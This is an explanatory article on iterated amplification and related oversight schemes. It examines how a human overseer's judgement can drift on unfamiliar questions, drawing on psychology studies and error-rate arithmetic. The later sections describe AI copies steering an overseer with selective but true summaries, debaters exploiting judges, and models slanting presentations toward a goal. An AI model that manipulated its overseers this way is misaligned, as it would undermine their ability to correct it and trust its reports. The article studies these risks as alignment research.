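# Value drift of amplified human overseers facing questions outside human experience

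## What does the human do in iterated amplification, and what would drift mean?

Iterated amplification is a proposed way of training AI systems on tasks too hard for any person to perform or check alone. A person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the current AI, and developers train a new AI to imitate the team's answers. The person then works with copies of the new AI, and the cycle repeats. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed the idea during the 2010s, partly while at OpenAI. Its attraction is that human judgement stays in the training loop, so nobody has to write human values down as a formula.

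One worry is that this human judgement may fail in later rounds, when the person has to judge superhuman plans, new moral questions and possibly misleading material, none of which closely resembles anything in human experience. The values the AI learns would then shift even if every training step worked perfectly.

### The recursion and its limit

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts from tasks such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system, which have no automatic score and whose results no single person can judge well. For such tasks, developers usually use a proxy, something measurable that tends to correlate with the real goal. One of the paper's examples is user-reported satisfaction, but an AI that optimises it hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Amplification would replace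 the proxy with the judgement of a person who has a lot of help.

In the usual notation H is the human, also called the base overseer, and A[0] is the first AI. Amplify(H, A[n]) stands for H working with many copies of the AI from round n; this team is the amplified overseer. Distil stands for training a faster AI to reproduce the team's output. Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, writes the whole loop in one line:

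A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

In iterated amplification, the AI changes every round but the human, written H, stays the same, so H has no index in the pseudocode. This is easy to miss. A reader of Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), proposed correcting its pseudocode so that the amplified team would take H's place in the next round. Another commenter replied that H is the same human each time, with better helpers.

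Accounts differ on how capable the first AI is. Cotra supposes that A[0] can already do a personal assistant's work about as well as H, but faster and in many copies. In Christiano and colleagues' version, the first AI answers at random, so H ignores it and answers the easy questions alone. The AI learns to answer those, H uses its help to answer slightly harder ones, and the AI then learns these too. H and the AI together only ever have to be modestly better than the AI alone, but the small steps add up. A commenter under Cotra's post calculated that if A[0] is useless and H always has two helpers, a perfect A[n] imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. That is 1,023 people by round ten and more than a million by round twenty.

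If the loop ran forever with perfect copying, it would approach an ideal that Christiano calls HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would with the same help. In the notation above, HCH = Amplify(H, HCH). Nobody could build the infinite tree of people this requires. Christiano offered HCH as a precise but admittedly flawed stand-in for what a person would conclude with far more thought than a lifetime allows. It is useful for thinking about drift because its copying is perfect by definition, so any bad values in its answers come from the people in it or from the way they work together.

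### One question through two levels

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates a different method, debate, with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" The same question can show what H does in iterated amplification. Suppose it is February and the person asking likes warm weather and has a limited budget. H writes smaller questions instead of looking up flights. What would two weeks in Alaska or Bali be like, and what would each trip cost? Could anything stop this person from making either trip? Each question goes to a separate copy of the current AI.

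The copy given the question about obstacles splits it again, as H would. One subquestion is whether the person has a valid passport, and another is how soon a new one could arrive. The answers are that the person has no valid passport and that a new one would take two weeks with expedited service. The copy then returns a single sentence saying that Bali is possible if the person applies now.

H reads this alongside the two short reports on Alaska and Bali, without ever seeing the passport rules or the fares. H then has to decide how much money and paperwork warm weather is worth, because the reports don't include that judgement. Christiano and colleagues note that combining subanswers usually takes value judgements as well as facts, so H's values enter the system at this step. They also enter when H picks the subquestions, since no copy would have looked at the passport if H had not thought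 to ask about obstacles.

In real training, each round performs only one split of the tree, because the AI has already learned the skills for the deeper levels in earlier rounds. The finished AI may reach its answers in a quite different way. H also answers only a fraction of the questions in person. Christiano and colleagues train a second model, H′, to predict how H splits questions and combines answers, and H′ then generates the training data. Some such stand-in seems unavoidable, because there would be too many decisions for a person to evaluate. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, doubts that the scheme would ever work well, and he points out that even one person going about a day considers several plans a second. He estimates that overseeing a useful amount of AI work plan by plan would take billions or trillions of evaluations.

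In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written program in place of the human, H. The AI learned almost as quickly as it did from correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. These results are decent evidence that the loop can be stable, but they are not evidence about drift, because the program had no values that could shift.

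### Why later rounds bring new questions

A holiday is well within H's experience, and questions at that level give little cause for worry, but later questions go beyond that level because each round is meant to produce an AI that can take on more than the last. Armstrong writes T[n] for the tasks that A[n] attempts and P[n] for the set of policies it can choose among, a rough measure of its power. He accepts that some process could probably guarantee that if A[n] acts in people's interests on T[n] using P[n], then so does A[n+1], on those same tasks with those same powers. But the scheme needs A[n+1] to behave well on T[n+1] using P[n+1], which is much harder to show. His simplest illustration is a spam filter, which serves its users well as long as it has no influence over who sends or receives messages.

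In the transit system example, Christiano and colleagues break the comparison of two designs into usefulness, cost and risk, and break those down further. Some of the resulting questions need only research, such as the average speed of each design. Others are about which risks a city should accept, or how much people today should pay for benefits that arrive decades later. People can have opinions on these questions, but few have ever had to settle them for a whole city, and in a later round H might face them for a whole economy.

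Decomposing questions also produces new ones. Christiano and colleagues warn that the AI must train on every subquestion that comes up, as well as on the questions people wanted answered, and they leave it to the system's designer to assemble that mixture. So H, or H′ imitating H, may face subquestions that no person would ask another.

Drift is serious because amplification has no outside check. The rules of Go determine who won, but in amplification, as Christiano and colleagues put it, the objective is "implicit in the way that the human coordinates the copies". If H combines the copies' answers badly on a strange question, no separate score reveals the mistake, and the next AI learns the bad combination as correct.

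### Three things people call drift

Christiano acknowledged this danger in *Corrigibility* (2017), writing that as developers build more powerful teams of humans and AIs, "their values may effectively drift". The word "drift" covers at least three different events.

Drift sometimes means a copying error, in which the trained AI fails to reproduce what the amplified overseer would have said and the next round builds on the mistake. This is a fault in distillation. Armstrong notes that small errors may creep in, but otherwise sets the problem aside as an empirical matter.

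Drift can also mean that H changes as a person. Someone who spends months reading the output of ever more capable assistants may end up with different convictions. Armstrong imagines an H whose views have changed a great deal during amplification, and who suspects that a new H at a higher level would not come to share them. This H might be tempted to use manipulation to steer the later rounds.

In the least obvious case, H does not change at all. H has the same character and habits of thought as in round one, but the questions are new, and H answers them in ways that H would reject after good reflection. Armstrong's example is a person who values friendship and love without having defined them in much detail. People don't need that detail in ordinary life, but H does when the question is a plan for reshaping society. H's choices at that point fill in the gaps, perhaps with some empty ritual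 in place of actual friendship or love. H may also forget some other value that H holds at the decisive moment.

These events call for different tests. Developers can test for a copying error by putting the same question to A[n+1] and to the team it was supposed to imitate. They can test for a change in H by asking H the same questions before and after. If H is unchanged but faces unfamiliar questions, they would have to compare H's answers with what H would say after good reflection, and nobody has those answers.

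Value drift on the human side of the scheme means the last two events, in which the person changes, or stays the same but faces questions they aren't equipped to answer. Better machine learning would reduce copying errors, but it would also reproduce these human failures more faithfully.

### The overseer and the user

Christiano separates two human roles. The overseer supplies the judgement from which the AI learns to reason, and the user is the person whose wishes the finished AI tries to serve. He compares the overseer to an engineer at Google and the user to somebody visiting google.com. The engineer trains a general question-answering system, and the product then uses that system to work out what to do next for a particular visitor. If the engineer's motives were imperfect, the product would be imperfectly loyal to the visitor.

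A company can select its overseers, train them, and arrange their work so that their remaining weaknesses do less harm. It cannot do the same with users, because a carefully trained substitute would not want the same things as the person the AI is there to help. Users' values may well change too in a world full of powerful AI, but that is a separate problem. H in the recursion is the overseer, and an error in the overseer's judgement affects every user of the finished system.

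Christiano mainly wants the overseer to pass on a disposition he calls corrigibility. His 2017 essay uses the word broadly, for an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right system and correct it if they did not. Such an AI also keeps people informed about its behaviour, helps them clarify what they want, and leaves them in effective control. Other writers often use the word more narrowly, for an AI that does not resist being switched off. Christiano thinks corrigibility is easier to learn than a full set of human values, because an AI does not need to know a person deeply to predict that they want the off button to work and do not want to be lied to. He also expects a corrigible system to notice and manage drift in its other values, but it can do this only if its corrigibility survives the later rounds.

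Debate is a related method that gives the human a different job. In the version Irving and colleagues describe, two AIs answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One AI wins exactly when the other loses. On the holiday question, one AI proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that the expedited service takes two weeks. The judge then has to rule only on that point, not on the rest of the travel research. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting. Amplification gives each subquestion to an independent copy of the AI, whereas in a debate the answers come from an AI that is trying to win.

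### How much present-day oversight resembles the scheme

Parts of amplification are in daily use, but the whole loop is still a proposal. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement", mostly because people rate a model's outputs and training then favours the outputs they rated highly. They list iterated amplification among the proposed ways of extending that judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) likewise treats splitting hard tasks into checkable pieces as something developers could do.

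Distillation is the most ordinary part of iterated amplification. According to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, developers can already recover most or all of a strong model's performance cheaply by training a weaker one to imitate its outputs. AI also routinely helps human checkers in some places. Maja Trębacz's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) describes an AI reviewer that examines every internal code change at OpenAI, and names over-reliance by developers as a risk. The reviewer and the code generator are part of the same model, a little like A[n] helping H to judge the work of A[n+1]. Debate has also been used in training, but only experimentally. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which debate reduced reward hacking (earning reward without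 doing the task) and other work in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

Recent work has also returned to the tree of subtasks, often changing the human's place in it or removing the human. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that split a task, delegate the parts to themselves and grade their own subtasks, with no person at any node. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), which draws on the 2018 amplification paper, keeps a person in the tree, but the AI builds the tree and the person only selects or ranks options at each point.

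Shi and colleagues tested a similar reversal as part of a study with 416 raters. In their version, the AI divides the task, fills in the parts it is confident about and gives the uncertain ones to the person. Group accuracy rose slightly with this help, from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on questions the AI alone had got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The comparison is observational, so it does not prove that the help caused the fall. On one of the eight datasets, the AI had filled in 96% of the subtasks before the raters saw them, so they mostly reviewed its answers. Unlike H in Christiano's scheme, the raters did not choose the subquestions.

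## How can judgement shift if the human stays the same?

A person's verdict depends on the question and on what the person already has in mind, much of it left over from recent cases. We can write the verdict as H(x, c), where x is the question and c is that context. Even if H stays the same from the first round of amplification to the last, the verdicts can go wrong, because later rounds involve a different x and may involve a different c.

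Asking H the old questions again can reveal a shift caused by recent cases, but not a failure that appears only on new questions.

### A small region of good sense

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing critic of alignment proposals, argued in 2018 that there is no reason to expect human values to be free of distributional shift, the problem that trained models often work well on inputs like their training data and badly on others. The human mind, too, consists at least partly of learned modules that nobody designed with much foresight. Even an AI that sincerely tried to help could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up, or put them in situations where their values no longer apply or give more or less random answers.

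Dai had thought of human error as something like software bugs, with sensible behaviour almost everywhere and failures in rare edge cases. The comparison led Dai to picture sensible behaviour only in a small region with a hard-to-define boundary, and a lot of bad behaviour all around it. The difference matters a lot for amplification. If H has scattered bugs, later rounds will run into a few more of them, and developers can hope to find and patch them. If H's good sense covers only a small region, every round that extends the AI's tasks takes H closer to the edge or past it, and H may not notice.

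One commenter in the discussion asked how a value system could be wrong about values, and expected to feel indifferent between two completely alien situations, not to rank them at random. Dai answered that values apply to people's mental models of the world and not to the world directly, so a strange enough situation breaks the model before the values can apply. Dai also thought some values are more arbitrary than others. A value caused by a cosmic ray hitting someone's brain has a weaker claim than one learned in childhood or one with a deep philosophical justification, and random extrapolations seem more like the value caused by the cosmic ray. Indifference would help little in amplification anyway, because H has to return some answer unless the procedure lets H decline, and the next AI learns that answer.

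A better objection came from another researcher, who agreed that people's intuitive value judgements would go horribly wrong in unfamiliar situations but was not convinced that their slow, explicit reasoning would. Such reasoning has already served people well in environments far from those in which they evolved, whereas an image classifier can fail on a picture barely different from its training images. People reasoning slowly should also notice when a case is strange. Dai granted that intuition and reasoning check each other, but pointed out that both can err in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning, or a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. And a person who rightly feels confused still has to decide what to do. Dai thought explicit reasoning might eventually lead to correct judgements, though perhaps only for the small fraction of people who are especially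 good at it.

Christiano replied that inputs on which people behave badly certainly exist, and that deliberating well is hard, much harder than manipulating someone's values. He doubted that the parallel with machine learning adds much, because the problem's details and the available remedies differ. For example, developers can retrain a classifier on millions of corrected cases, which they cannot do to H, but H can ask for a week to think or object that a question makes no sense. Christiano also suggested that an AI could answer to people in some safe environment, or to an idealised version of them, rather than to people as they are in the real world, and he thought amplification could produce such an AI. Dai responded that even idealised humans might not be perfectly safe.

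Christiano described his remaining disagreement with Dai as mild and quantitative, concerning how important the various problems are and how much extra work on each would achieve. That seems right. Both accept that H's judgement fails somewhere, but neither measured how much of amplification's work lies beyond that point. Dai's 2025 list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, still includes distributional shift as a source of human safety problems, and it also names iterated amplification among the alignment ideas with problems of their own. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, has since taken up the general point. It calls the cognitive and social properties of human judgements "strikingly under-examined" and lists "biased and context-sensitive judgement" first among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

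### How a 1% error rate can become 40%

In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote both that paper and the 2018 debate proposal, made the disagreement more precise by distinguishing two distributions of questions. The natural distribution is the mix that people ordinarily face, and the induced distribution is the mix that an oversight procedure actually sends to its human judges. Suppose tests show that H answers at most a share ε of questions wrongly, where a wrong answer is one that H would reject after good reflection. That result may hold for one distribution and not the other. Irving was writing about debate, where trained debaters determine the induced mix. He warned that they might steer a judge who gets few ordinary questions wrong towards questions so odd that the judge gets most of them wrong.

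In amplification the induced mix comes from the way H and the AI copies split up tasks, and the same arithmetic applies. Let μ(x) be the natural probability of question x, let ν(x) be its induced probability, and let r be the largest value that ν(x)/μ(x) takes for any question. If E is the set of questions that H answers wrongly, then

ν(E) = Σ ν(x) ≤ Σ r·μ(x) = r·μ(E) ≤ r·ε

where both sums run over the questions in E. The error rate on induced questions is therefore at most ε times r.

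With ε = 1% and r = 40, H's error rate can rise from 1% to 40% without any change in H's opinions. A ratio of 40 is plausible. Questions about how much people today should pay for benefits decades away, for example, might make up one in a thousand natural questions but one in 25 of those that reach H. Out of 10,000 equally common natural questions, H would get 100 wrong. If the procedure asks each of those 100 forty times as often, each makes up 0.4% of the questions H receives instead of 0.01%, and together they make up 40%. If a plan depends on ten such judgements and the errors are independent, the chance that H gets all ten right falls from about 90% to about 0.6%.

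The real error rate could be far below the 40% ceiling. The exact induced error rate is the natural one multiplied by the average ratio over the questions H gets wrong. If the procedure reshuffles the questions without regard to H's weaknesses, that average is about 1 and H still errs about 1% of the time. Debate training works against this, because it rewards a debater for finding questions on which the judge errs in its favour. Amplification has no built-in opponent, but unfamiliarity may have a similar effect, because people tend to do worse on questions they seldom meet, and those are the questions whose ratio can become very large.

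With ε at 1%, the bound is uninformative once r reaches 100. A question that nobody would ordinarily face has a natural probability of zero, which makes r infinite. So a good record on ordinary questions guarantees nothing about the superhuman plans and new moral questions of later rounds. This is Dai's small region in another notation. The guarantee also fails when the questions change slowly. If each round at most doubles the frequency of any question, r could be as high as 2ⁿ after n rounds, so the ceiling on H's errors rises from 1% to 64% in six rounds and passes 100% in the seventh.

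Developers could avoid this compounding by measuring H's errors again in every round, on the induced questions. They know the distribution of these questions because they can log whatever reaches H, but possibly nobody knows the natural distribution. However, as a commenter pointed out to Irving, many of the questions have no known right answer to check H against. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes supply a better answer. That should work for estimating the average speed of a proposed train line, but it is much less clear that it works for deciding how much risk a city should accept. Debate protocols that tolerate a share of human errors also still need someone to specify which distribution of questions the share is measured over.

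### Standards that follow recent cases

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies that kept the question fixed and changed only the cases that came before it. Most used simple stimuli, and one was about research ethics.

In the ethics study, 84 Harvard students acted as a review board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments on people. The researchers had already asked 361 online raters whether such experiments should be allowed, and used the average scores to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ethical proposal had participants list the cities they would most like to visit. An ambiguous one gave them a plant, told them it was a natural remedy for itching, and recorded their reaction when it made them itch. Half of the students saw a stable mix in which a third of the proposals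 were unethical. For the rest, the unethical share stayed at a third for 96 trials and then fell in steps to about 4% for the last 72. These students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals at the end than at the start, while the students who saw the stable mix judged them much as before.

In the studies with coloured dots, participants judged up to 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue. As blue dots became rare, participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. This shift appeared whether the change was gradual or sudden, and even when participants were warned that blue dots would become less common. Asking people to be consistent did not reduce the shift. When the researchers also offered a $10 bonus to the five most consistent participants, the shift in the statistical model was about 30% smaller than with no instruction or bonus. When the researchers made blue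 dots more common, people became stricter about what counted as blue.

An overseer in amplification could drift towards being stricter or more lenient. If crudely harmful plans disappear from H's queue because the AI has improved, H may start rejecting plans that H would have approved in round one. If harmful plans become more common, H may get used to them. Either shift could happen without persuasion or a change in H's character.

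The later standard is not necessarily wrong. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas when yellow ones run out, but a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. There is also no objectively correct verdict on the itching plant. The ethics study therefore shows that the students were inconsistent, passing a kind of proposal early and rejecting the same kind late, but it does not show which verdict they would stand by. Inconsistency alone is a problem for an AI that learns from those verdicts, because its training data then depend on which other proposals were in the queue.

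*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) reviews later attempts to explain the effect. The leading candidate is range–frequency theory, in which people judge an item partly by its position between the mildest and most extreme cases they have seen and partly by its rank among them. Suppose a proposal scores 5 for harm on a range from 0 to 10, so its position is 0.5. If a third of recent proposals were worse, its rank is 0.67, and an equal mix of the two gives 0.58. If only 4% were worse, its rank is 0.96 and the mix rises to 0.73. But if a few of those rare bad cases were so much worse that the range stretched to 20, the position would drop to 0.25 and the mix to about 0.6, close to the original 0.58. Levari (2022) reported a similar result, in which widening the range of the rare category reduced or removed the effect. If this also holds for proposals, keeping a few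 terrible ones in H's queue might steady H's standards.

The effect has held up for colours. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* describes two experiments that reproduced it, and range–frequency theory could predict its size and time course. The effect is less regular in social judgements. Albrecht and Spektor cite work by Devine and colleagues in which people's judgements of body size shifted for women but not for men, which would not be expected if the mechanism were purely automatic. Carry-over from one item to the next may explain much of the effect, in which case it is always present and a changing mix of items only makes it visible.

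Rarity makes some judges overlook cases instead of seeing too many. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), annotators missed 51.1% of the target cases on average when these made up a tenth of the items. Feedback may partly explain the difference, since people who learn of their mistakes have some reason to favour the common answer. Combining several annotators' judgements reduced most kinds of error in that study but not this one, because a majority vote reinforces a mistake that most of the voters make. This is discouraging for HCH, an idealised tree of humans consulting humans, since all of its members are copies of one person and would share that person's leanings.

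H′, the model that imitates H's decisions in amplification, could have yet another bias. Albrecht and Spektor trained a neural network on a similar sequence of examples. On a test set where one category was rare, it recognised only 61% of the rare items but nearly all of the common ones. This is only weak evidence about H′, because the network was tiny and learned from a fixed rule rather than from human verdicts.

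### People judging AI output

Dots and one-line proposals are very different from what an overseer would read. Studies of people judging AI output are more similar, and several also find that people's standards shift.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studied nine software practitioners as they each spent up to 40 minutes building automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The model usually had to pick out well-known people, places and organisations in 100 tweets. The practitioners marked its outputs good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen selected the checks that best matched their marks. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough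 for most entries to be proper nouns. Others became unsure whether "Nike" was acceptable if the tweet had only said "#Nike".

Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover their criteria by grading. One participant twice gave a bad mark to an output that did not seem bad, purely to be consistent with earlier marks. An overseer who strongly wanted to be consistent could do the same, and the next AI would learn a judgement that the overseer no longer held.

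Some of this change is surely healthy. Somebody who sees an unexpected fault and adds a rule against it has learned something about what they want, and banning such changes would make the grading worse. But the change counts against the idea that developers could write down H's standards before the first round and hold every later H to them. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, since the participants were adapting them to the behaviour of the particular model. They could not test this with nine participants, one short session each and no comparison group. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also asks how much of the change is genuine drift and how much is a reaction to the specific outputs on the screen. Its domain experts had set criteria based on their knowledge of the field, but they too revised and expanded them after seeing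 outputs.

Experts' ratings of the same idea can also change without any clear trend. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate two sets of research ideas, typically about three weeks apart. Each set had six ideas from an AI and one written by humans, which was the same both times. The researchers didn't know it would be repeated. Agreement between a person's two ratings of that idea was moderate, at 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A change in one person's rating had to be about 4.4 points out of 10 to be confidently distinguished from noise. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant.

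Despite the paper's title, this is better evidence of noise than of drift. The difference matters for amplification because random scatter tends to average out when an AI learns from many verdicts, but a shared shift remains. The weight researchers gave to criteria such as originality and clarity stayed stable, which is mildly reassuring about their values. Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI evaluator to the first set of ratings and let it choose the ideas for the second. Its choices appeared to be an improvement, but the improvement disappeared when the team corrected for the change in how people rated the repeated idea. That correction relies on the same uncertain 0.44-point rise, so the lost improvement is not firm evidence of drift either.

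The largest study's result is much harder to explain as noise. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two anonymous AI answers and either choose one, call a tie or reject both as bad. They kept only pairs of models whose versions never changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged about 17% over the period, and for a given pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs with many votes in both years.

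A change in who was voting does not explain the rise in harshness. Votes from the same network address became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. Controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts hardly changed the trend. Chen and colleagues cannot say whether people had raised their standards or had become better at spotting flaws. An address may also cover several people, and because the data contain no text, harder prompts that the controls missed could still account for part of the trend.

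Preferences between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024 the stronger model won the same share of decisive votes throughout, while rejections of both answers rose by about 14 points. A simple explanation is that voters reject both answers when neither seems to meet their minimum standard, but choose between them only by which seems better. An overseer whose standard creeps upwards over the rounds will therefore approve fewer plans while ranking them much as before. This is a reason to ask H for comparisons where possible. Comparisons give no protection when both plans are beyond H's understanding, because H's view of each plan's quality is then unreliable.

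Unchanged reference items can also show that a standard has shifted. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly shift from other models' pairs and subtracted it from each model's own results, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Developers could similarly mix old plans into each round of H's work. They should not remove every change they find, since H may have had good reasons for some.

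These shifts seem to build up over months. Voters did not judge more harshly after comparing stronger models, whereas Levari and colleagues found that people adjusted quickly within a single session. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a similar negative result for people correcting labels that an AI had suggested. Their early experience of the AI's accuracy had no strong or lasting effect on how they treated its later suggestions. Their existing attitudes to AI mattered more, and those with favourable attitudes left more of its errors uncorrected.

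### From single sessions to rounds of training

Short experiments can show that people's standards move without persuasion or a change of character, and that a warning may not stop this. They provide much less evidence about how far an overseer's standards would move in amplification. The students in the ethics study worked alone, read a sentence or two and pressed a key, with no record of their earlier verdicts. H would have AI helpers that could find the most similar plan from an earlier round and show what H decided about it. Levari's instruction to be consistent failed with people who could not remember the exact shade of a dot seen 500 trials earlier, so that result may be a poor guide to an overseer who can reread past decisions and the reasons for them.

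The experiments also do not test most of Dai's argument. Dots, tweets and ethics proposals are all within ordinary human experience, and participants shifted where they drew the line between cases they understood. An overseer judging a plan for a whole economy may have no such line. Order effects, where the order in which people see moral cases changes their verdicts, raise a similar difficulty for moral questions.

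The largest gap in the evidence is whether the shift accumulates over rounds. Amplification would train an AI on H's shifted verdicts, and that AI's output would become the context for H's next verdicts, which could increase or reduce the shift. Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they tuned an AI evaluator to people's ratings and had the same people rate its choices, but they ran only one round. A more direct test would run several rounds with the same judges, training the AI on their verdicts each time, and show a second group the same sequence of AI outputs without training on that group's verdicts. If the first group's verdicts on a fixed set of old cases moved further each round than the second group's, the feedback loop itself would be adding to the drift.

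## Can a person judge a plan that no person could have made?

The students who reviewed experiments and the visitors who voted on chatbot answers could see what they were judging, but in later rounds of amplification H often will not be able to. A plan for a national economy might be millions of words long and depend on forecasts that no person could reproduce. H has to rely on copies of the AI to describe the plan and predict its results, so H judges their reports rather than the plan itself.

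### Steering with true facts

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Armstrong compares H, the human overseer, to a king with all-seeing ministers, who stand for the AI copies advising H. The king makes every decision but knows only what the ministers tell him. If the copies agreed to lie, H would have no defence. Armstrong thinks honest copies pose a more severe problem, because nobody has defined what makes a summary informative as well as accurate, and it is easy to manipulate people with strictly true statements.

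A small calculation shows how much room accuracy leaves. Suppose there are 100 true and relevant facts about a plan, and H has time for five. The number of possible summaries is

C(100, 5) = 100! / (5! × 95!) = 75,287,520

Choosing one five-fact summary from 100 facts takes about 26 bits of information, the equivalent of 26 yes-or-no choices, while H's verdict to approve or reject is a single bit. Many of these summaries would lead H to the same verdict, so 26 bits is an upper limit on how much the choice of summary could steer H, not a measure of how much it would. But an honest summary can be very lopsided. If only ten of the 100 facts favour the plan, 252 of the possible summaries contain only favourable facts. A random choice would produce one of these about once in 300,000 tries, but a summariser that leans towards approval could pick one every time, and a fact-checker would pass every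 sentence.

H could ask for the five most important facts instead. But importance depends on values, and H's values may be too vague or contradictory to settle which facts those are. Suppose H wants to save commuters' time and keep neighbourhoods intact, but has never had to decide how many hours are worth one demolished street. H might approve a transit plan if the summary starts with the hours saved, and reject it if the summary starts with the families who would have to move. H had not yet formed a preference, so neither summary hides one. Armstrong concludes that H would endorse choices the copies had in effect already made. If nobody was steering H, H would settle the conflict more or less at random. Armstrong also suspects that every way of summarising a plan changes H's preferences to some extent.

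That last suspicion may be true without being a decisive objection. If H reaches the same verdict after reading many different summaries, the choice of summary hardly matters, and if the verdict changes, H at least learns that the question is unsettled. Christiano, replying under Armstrong's post, did not see why inconsistent values in particular would be a problem for corrigible AI. But even a corrigible copy that sincerely wants to inform H has to choose which five facts to give H.

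Armstrong points out that a shared bias among the copies is enough to cause all of this, even without a plot. Suppose 20 copies each summarise a different part of a plan whose good and bad points are evenly balanced, and each reports five facts. A slight bias gives each reported fact a 60% chance of being favourable instead of 50%. A single summary then has a favourable majority 68% of the time, which H could easily put down to chance. Across all 100 reported facts, the favourable ones outnumber the rest about 97% of the time. Biases in different directions would mostly cancel out, but copies of one model are likely to be biased the same way. Training that favours whatever H approves could strengthen the bias.

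Current models shift their presentation in this way when they have a goal. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations the same six facts about a decision, three favourable and three unfavourable, in each of 160 scenarios. They asked for a summary twice, once neutrally and once with an ordinary institutional aim, such as encouraging people to invest. The aim rarely changed which facts the models included, but with it all 12 configurations put favourable facts earlier on average and used wording that better suited the goal. For instance, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900".

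With only six facts, the models had little need to leave anything out, so the test is weak evidence of how they would select from a hundred. The researchers also supplied the goal and did not measure whether readers changed their minds. Still, the models were biased in the same direction without being told to mislead or having any contact with each other.

### Asking for rival summaries

H can ask one copy to make the best case for a plan and another to make the best case against it, instead of relying on one summary. If each picks its strongest points, H should learn the most important facts on both sides, even with 90 facts left unread. But almost any large plan has five impressive advantages and five alarming drawbacks, and H still has to weigh them.

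Carro and colleagues found some evidence that hearing both sides helps. Their participants judged claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, before and after reading an AI debate. By design, about half started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group, people could question a single AI adviser assigned to argue for either the true or the false answer, and their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Debate seems to correct some false beliefs, although 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Pooling several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, but copies of one H would probably gain less from voting.

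The single adviser in that study argued for the wrong answer about half the time. It is much harder to improve on an AI that is usually right. In a preliminary experiment in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. The AI alone got 75% right. People who talked to it freely got 69%, and people who also saw its arguments for both answers got 73%. Seeing both sides may have reduced the loss in accuracy, but people using the AI still did not outperform the AI alone.

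Rival summaries can also mislead through style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people judged debates about detective stories. Rhetorical tricks shifted verdicts towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right. This happened even though judges heard both sides argue from the same story.

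### Inspecting the tree

In another reply to Armstrong, a commenter who had worked with a research group developing amplification said that it divides a problem into tasks a person can understand. H, or an auditor, can inspect any branch of the tree to see where an answer came from. People could also isolate the moral questions and test those especially thoroughly. This is an advantage over a single opaque answer. The commenter admitted that such checks get more complicated after distillation, because the trained AI may no longer reach its answers through the tree.

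Even an intact tree is too big for H to read in full. If every question splits into ten through six levels, the tree has 1,111,111 questions. Spending 20 minutes on each of 1,000 questions would take 333 hours and cover 0.09% of the tree. H would do better to follow the branches that the conclusion depends on, but may need the AI to identify them. A slight bias shared by all the copies would be even harder to find, because every branch might look reasonable. H could detect it only by comparing many summaries with the facts they left out.

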